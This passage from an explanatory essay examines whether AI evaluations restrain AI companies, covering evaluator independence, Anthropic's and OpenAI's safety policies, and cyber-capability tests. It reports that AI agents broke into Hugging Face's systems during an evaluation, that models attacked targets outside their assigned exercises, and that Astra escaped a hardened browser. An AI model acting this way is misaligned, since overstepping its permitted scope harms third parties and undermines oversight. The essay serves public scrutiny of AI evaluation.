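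The same commenter defended evaluators by comparing AI regulation with the regulation of medicines in the United States. Companies could once sell whatever medicines they liked. Congress added rules over several decades, and in 1962, after a public outcry over a disaster, it greatly strengthened the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The commenter argued that the earlier rules laid the groundwork for this change, and that evaluators are now trying to do the same for AI much faster.

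The history is a little different, and it supports both sides. In 1938, after a liquid medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed about a hundred people, Congress required drug makers to show that new medicines were safe. The 1962 law also required them to show that new medicines worked. Congress passed it in response to thalidomide, which had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly outside the United States. Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the FDA, had kept the drug off the American market because she found the manufacturer's evidence inadequate.

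Kelsey's case shows the value of having competent reviewers in place before a disaster, as the commenter argued. But she could refuse to approve thalidomide without proving it was dangerous because the law already put the burden of proof on the manufacturer. An AI evaluator in the same position today could only publish a worrying report, and only if the company's terms allowed it. Congress also acted after people had died, in both 1938 and 1962, and Alfour is worried about a disaster that would leave nobody alive to respond with a new law.

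### Access and independence

AI companies decide whether and when an evaluator gets access to a model before release, and on what confidentiality terms. Alfour says insiders have told him they cannot criticise the companies publicly without losing that access. He also points out that staff move between evaluators and AI companies. Barnes worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, and AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, led the governance team at OpenAI. Two of Apollo's co-founders left for Goodfire, a start-up that studies the inside of AI models partly to build better ones.

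Commenters disagreed about evaluators' ties to AI developers. One compared evaluators with financial regulators, who recruit from Wall Street because they need people who understand it, and asked Alfour to criticise what evaluators had done rather than whom they knew. Alfour answered that people conceal their conduct, so their connections are useful evidence, even if weaker. Another commenter thought that evaluators and developers belonged to one social group with similar beliefs, and that a competent team from outside it would be very valuable. This seems the most reasonable version of the worry, because people who trained in the same places may overlook the same dangers even when they act in good faith.

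The terms of access are a more serious problem. Even the commenter who disliked the argument about staff agreed, and METR has confirmed much of it. METR said in a statement that nobody should consider it to have audited GPT-4 or Claude. It described its work on them as informal pilots or research collaborations, done under confidentiality agreements and without the access a proper evaluation would need. Nobody had formally expected the results to inform decisions about release. Barnes repeated in her interview that METR had not provided "meaningful oversight", and added that it had no formal authorisation to alert anyone if it found something concerning.

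METR later said it had published the statement partly because it did not want to "accidentally safety-wash". People had begun to assume that it had official relationships with all the companies and would warn the public if anything was badly wrong. METR gave this explanation in reply to a suggestion that companies would use outside evaluators more if enough capable ones existed. It accepted that its own capacity was limited, but thought companies' reluctance to share access and information mattered more.

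Barnes described this reluctance. Companies wanted METR to promise to test every model on request, so that they could say METR had tested their models. METR was more interested in working out what real oversight would involve. It wanted evaluators to see a company's best internal models, and to be able to say publicly when the company had rejected their recommendation. It also wanted employees to be able to check what the company had told the evaluators. Barnes also proposed less demanding arrangements, such as placing an outsider on the company's own testing team.

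So METR recognised the danger of safety-washing before Alfour's essay and tried to avoid it. That counts against any suggestion that METR set out to reassure people. It also supports Alfour's account of who was in charge, since METR had no power to impose a better arrangement and could only turn down a poor one.

Alfour's claim that evaluators consistently avoid mentioning extinction is less well supported. His evidence is a Google search for the word, which returned no results on AISI's website, two on METR's and one on Apollo's. But in her interview Barnes discussed the chance that an AI takeover would lead to human extinction, called the situation "very alarming" and told listeners not to assume that experts had it under control. The search may still indicate that the organisations' own publications rarely mention extinction, and officials are perhaps more likely to read those.

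Apollo warned in 2023 that an auditor with only a few large customers has reason to please them, as financial auditors did before the 2008 crisis, and proposed that regulators choose the auditors. In January 2026 it announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. If AI companies provide much of Apollo's income, its warning now applies more strongly to Apollo itself.

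None of the new laws adopts Apollo's remedy. Under the EU's code, the company appoints its own evaluator. In Illinois, it will hire its own auditor, although the auditor must not have a financial interest in the company or a fee that depends on what it finds. Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's head of policy, has founded a non-profit called Averi to set standards for such audits. *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI* reports that Averi will not carry out audits itself. Miranda Bogen writes in *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem* that people use "auditing" for very different activities, and that an audit can become a box-ticking exercise that gives false confidence. Standards would help with this problem.

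### Proposals between the two sides

In a second paper from 2024, Barnett and Thiergart propose keeping the tests but putting the burden on developers. Regulators should make a developer list the assumptions behind its evaluations and justify each one. Many of these assumptions, such as that the testers brought out the model's full abilities, underlie any inability argument. Development would have to halt if the tests showed unacceptable danger or if the developer could not justify the assumptions.

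This rule removes the advantage a company now gets from a weak test, because a result nobody can defend would count against continuing. It is also much stricter than it first appears, because Barnett and Thiergart think developers cannot currently justify many of these assumptions well, so a regulator who enforced it today might have to stop frontier development. In the short run that is close to what Alfour wants, but under this rule developers could start again once the science of testing had improved.

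Siméon Campos, who founded the French non-profit SaferAI, made a related criticism of Anthropic's scaling policy in October 2023, when it was new. He argued that it left out the first step of ordinary risk management, stating how much risk is acceptable. A company should state this as the probability of a harm of a given severity, then estimate the actual risk and reduce it until it is low enough. If a threshold only describes what a model can do, the public cannot tell from it what danger the company is accepting on their behalf. The EU's later code is closer to what he proposed. Signatories must explain how they decide whether a risk is acceptable, and they commit to estimating how likely and how severe each risk is. These estimates will be very uncertain for events that have never happened, but a regulator can at least challenge them.

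Holden Karnofsky defended scaling policies that same month as a compromise. He was then at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, and later joined Anthropic. He thought the world was not ready for very powerful AI and would have preferred a global pause, but too few people agreed. People who doubt the danger can still promise to stop if tests reveal it, since the promise would restrict them little if they are right.

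Karnofsky recognised that people might treat these voluntary promises as a substitute for regulation, and Alfour believes they have. The compromise also depends on companies keeping their promises when a test result makes that expensive, and under the American state laws they still decide what to promise.

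## What companies have done with evaluation results

If evaluations mainly make companies look responsible, bad results should rarely restrict what companies do. In his 2026 essay *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, Alfour writes that, as far as he knows, no outside evaluation has ever forced a company to do anything. He also believes that none has led a company to block, postpone or constrain a model before deployment, let alone during development.

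The second claim is easier to refute than the first, because a company can choose to fix a fault that outside testers found even if nobody can force it to. In 2026, companies delayed, restricted or altered several models because of what those models could do, whether or not the claim was true when Alfour wrote it. In most cases, though, they acted on their own tests.

### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general release, citing a leap in its hacking ability. It let selected organisations use the model to secure their own software, in a programme called Project Glasswing. Calling a product too dangerous to sell also advertises it, so outside review of the claim is useful. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It found that the model's ability to exploit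 software flaws was about seven months ahead of the trend, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear.

AISI had also tested Mythos Preview before deployment. It was the first model to complete The Last Ones, AISI's simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended company network. This result supports Anthropic's decision but doesn't show that AISI influenced it.

Anthropic restricted the release but kept developing such models. On 9 June it launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. Defenders of evaluations can point out that organisations had two months to repair their software first. Critics can answer that nothing slowed the race, and one company could not have held the ability back for long. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*,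 an OpenAI model became the second to complete one of AISI's simulated attacks from start to finish.

### OpenAI's Critical rating

OpenAI went further with Astra, delaying some of the model's development as well as its release. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, explains that after internal tests and expert assessments, the company could not rule out that Astra had reached its Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI paused internal activities involving Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating and reported that the delays had lasted several weeks.

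A model can reach this level by exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems on its own, or by devising and carrying out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from start to finish, given only a general goal. Astra scored 100% on a benchmark of exploits for known flaws. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen these flaws in training, so it built another test from 20 newer flaws. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led tests, it also broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system.

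OpenAI's Preparedness Framework calls for stronger safeguards at this level, during development and before release. Under the April 2025 version, the company had to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI stopped some of its work on Astra and continued the rest under tighter security. Less than four weeks after its first warning, it judged the safeguards good enough for release. It also limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers at first. OpenAI acted on its own bad result, but it also decided which response was adequate.

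OpenAI's clearest halt to training was instead a response to AI agents breaking into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation called ExploitGym. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI paused certain training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, while it improved the isolation and monitoring of its systems. It held back some larger training runs for longer and restarted the main one on 28 August.

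An accident during a test interrupted training, which fits *The Compendium*'s description of a reactive framework fairly well. But OpenAI turned the accident into a new test, with targets that a model could attack instead of solving its assigned task. The older GPT-5.6 Sol, without its normal safeguards, tried to reach them in 56% of runs, and Astra never tried.

### AISI's hardest network

OpenAI had been using the Critical rating for three months when AISI published its strongest evidence for it. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network with stronger security than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra compromised the network in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 runs that finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

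Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that the newer Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for its predecessor. The five hours in the headline refers to the newer Astra's fastest run.

The test left out several things a real attacker would face. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and that the network had automated defences but no security staff to notice an attack. The network was also smaller than most company networks and had no real users. A configuration error gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended, as if they had already gained a foothold, although they had no login details.

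AISI thought the result supported the Critical rating because it showed that the models could carry out a new attack on a hardened network without human help. AISI had spent five months building Zero Energy and expected it to remain difficult for some time. The result doesn't show that a member of the public could use Astra to break into a real company.

Irregular, another outside tester, had found less. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* concluded that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but that its abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". OpenAI could have used that finding to argue for a lower rating, but it kept the higher one.

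OpenAI accepted that Astra was Critical and released it with safeguards. This fits poorly with the premise in *The Compendium* that people will dispute a dangerous threshold once a model reaches it. It fits Joe Collman's version better, since he expected that a company could accept a bad result and carry on.

### Whether outside tests held anything back

According to Thesis9, OpenAI told The Guardian that AISI had tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra and that OpenAI then launched the model with tighter safeguards. AISI ran its tests from 10 to 13 November, and OpenAI launched the model on 17 November. OpenAI may have tightened the safeguards because of AISI's results, or it may have already planned to.

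SecureBio's test of the same model is better evidence of outside influence. The group reported its preliminary findings on 30 October, and on 6 November OpenAI sent updated versions with the faulty backup safeguard repaired. OpenAI had changed a model before release in response to an outside evaluation, which contradicts Alfour's broader claim. But OpenAI had no obligation to make the repair, and only 18 days passed between SecureBio's first report and the launch.

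A third case might be stronger still. On 28 September AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra attacked targets outside its assigned exercise more often than earlier OpenAI models had. The next day, *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries* (Hale, 2026) reported that the company had withdrawn its planned release of GPT-6.1. If AISI's finding caused the withdrawal, an outside evaluation delayed a model's release, but the dates alone do not establish the cause.

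| | What prompted the action | Effect on release | Effect on development |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Mythos Preview** | Hacking ability, which AISI's tests also showed | Only selected organisations got access | No known halt |
| **GPT-6 Astra** | OpenAI's own tests | Some delay, then limited cyber access | Some work paused |
| **OpenAI's training runs** | An accident during a cyber evaluation | Not the purpose of the pause | Certain training stopped for at least two weeks |
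| **GPT-6.2 Astra** | SecureBio's test | No known delay | OpenAI repaired a backup safeguard |

None of these cases shows what the companies would have done without evaluations. OpenAI's engineers would probably have noticed that Astra was unusually good at hacking, and fear of lawsuits or angry customers might have led to similar restrictions. But the company might have noticed later, or found the danger easier to ignore if it had not defined a Critical level in advance. Alfour also makes a different comparison, with what would have happened if the people who built the tests had campaigned for a ban instead, and no company's behaviour can show that.

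### Changes to the promise to pause

A bad evaluation result matters more if the company has promised to stop when it gets one. Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy made such a promise. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the wording, which says the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if Anthropic's safety procedures could not keep up. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes the commitment as covering deployment too.

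Anthropic relaxed some of the testing rules before it changed the promise. In October 2024 it stopped requiring tests specified in advance and asked instead for a positive case that a model was far enough from a dangerous threshold. It dropped a numerical safety margin because it thought the science was too immature for anyone to know how large the margin should be. It also extended the normal interval between full assessments from three months to six, explaining that frequent deadlines had left too little time for thorough work.

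Anthropic (2026) admits on its policy updates page that some evaluations in the first year lacked basic elicitation techniques, though it thought the effect on safety was minimal. These were sensible reasons for changing the rules, but the changes gave Anthropic more discretion over how to interpret its results.

The larger change came in February 2026, when version 3.0 removed the general promise to pause. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world could become less safe. The company said this had not yet happened but looked likely enough to prepare for. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that Anthropic also blamed a lack of effective regulation.

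Anthropic still commits to delay in two cases, both involving models that cross its threshold for automating AI research. If it has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will wait until its own precautions are as good as theirs. Neither commitment applies in a close race against a careless competitor. A revision in April clarified that Anthropic may still pause whenever it thinks this is right.

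In July Anthropic also revised the threshold that triggers these commitments. It will not treat the threshold as crossed if AI greatly speeds up progress but other factors slow it enough to keep the overall rate steady. The company said it wants to detect the start of a dramatic acceleration. That is a coherent purpose, but under this definition AI could do much of the research before either commitment took effect.

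Some people had relied on the old promise. A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a forum discussion of the change, recalled Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. The blogger thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who followed the matter closely thought Anthropic had broken its commitments.

In April 2025, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another company released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to announce any such change and to keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's.

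These revisions are some of the best evidence for the critics. Karnofsky had defended scaling policies partly because companies could promise to stop if tests revealed danger, and Anthropic withdrew most of that promise because of competition. A defender of the tests can reply that they did not cause the withdrawal, and that *The Compendium* itself blames the AI race.

The new version is stricter in some respects. Anthropic must publish a report every three to six months explaining whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. It also recommends that all developers argue that their systems are safe and, ideally, have third parties judge the arguments. This is close to the burden of proof the critics want, but Anthropic will not commit to following these recommendations if other developers don't.

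Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview less than two months after withdrawing the general promise. Its policy did not clearly require the restriction, and even the July version has no separate threshold for cyberattacks. A test result can therefore influence a company's decisions even when the company has not promised to act on it, but outsiders then cannot predict what the company will do.

### How the policies score

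*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) had found such predictions difficult two months before Anthropic's rewrite. It scored twelve companies' policies on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria covered how a company identifies, evaluates and reduces risks, and how it decides who is responsible. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, and Cohere, another AI developer, scored lowest with 8%. The median was 18%.

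A company that copied the best practice of any competitor on each criterion would have scored 51%, so these scores are not simply the result of impossible standards. Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments had weakened over time without clear justification. Many companies wrote that they "may consider" a pause or would act "as appropriate", which made it hard to tell whether they had kept their commitments. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept.

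Siméon Campos, one of the researchers, had helped develop the approach they used, and his earlier criticism of Anthropic's policy had focused on acceptable risk, so the choice of criteria matters. The researchers scored what companies had written, which may differ from what the companies do. The study is therefore better evidence that the policies are only loosely binding than that the companies behave badly.

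### What companies explain about their results

In 2025, companies' reports on their models often did not explain how test scores supported claims of safety. OpenAI reported that its o3 model matched or beat human experts on most of its biology tests, but did not explain why it thought the model was still below its High threshold or what score would have changed that judgment. Google DeepMind gave results from six multiple-choice tests for Gemini 2.5 Pro without comparing them with human performance. Anthropic gave thresholds for many of Claude Sonnet 4's tests but mostly did not explain what crossing them would mean.

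Some of the scores were also probably too low. On a set of AI research tasks, Anthropic reported 0.24 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, although METR had already measured 0.51 for the previous version on the same tasks. Google DeepMind raised one model's score on its only test of AI research from about 0.15 to 0.72 after recalculating it to allow several attempts.

Reports in 2026 were better in some ways. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 separates the evaluations that informed the company's decisions about thresholds from those included only for information, so readers can see which results mattered. This fixes one of the earlier problems. OpenAI's account of Astra also sets out the conditions for a Critical rating and the evidence that the model met them. But in that case OpenAI was explaining why a model was dangerous, which is easier than explaining why a capable model falls short of a threshold.

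In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached one of its thresholds for automating AI research, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. It had already promised not to rely only on that judgement, and to publish a report on the risk of sabotage by each new frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, even if it thought the model was below the threshold.
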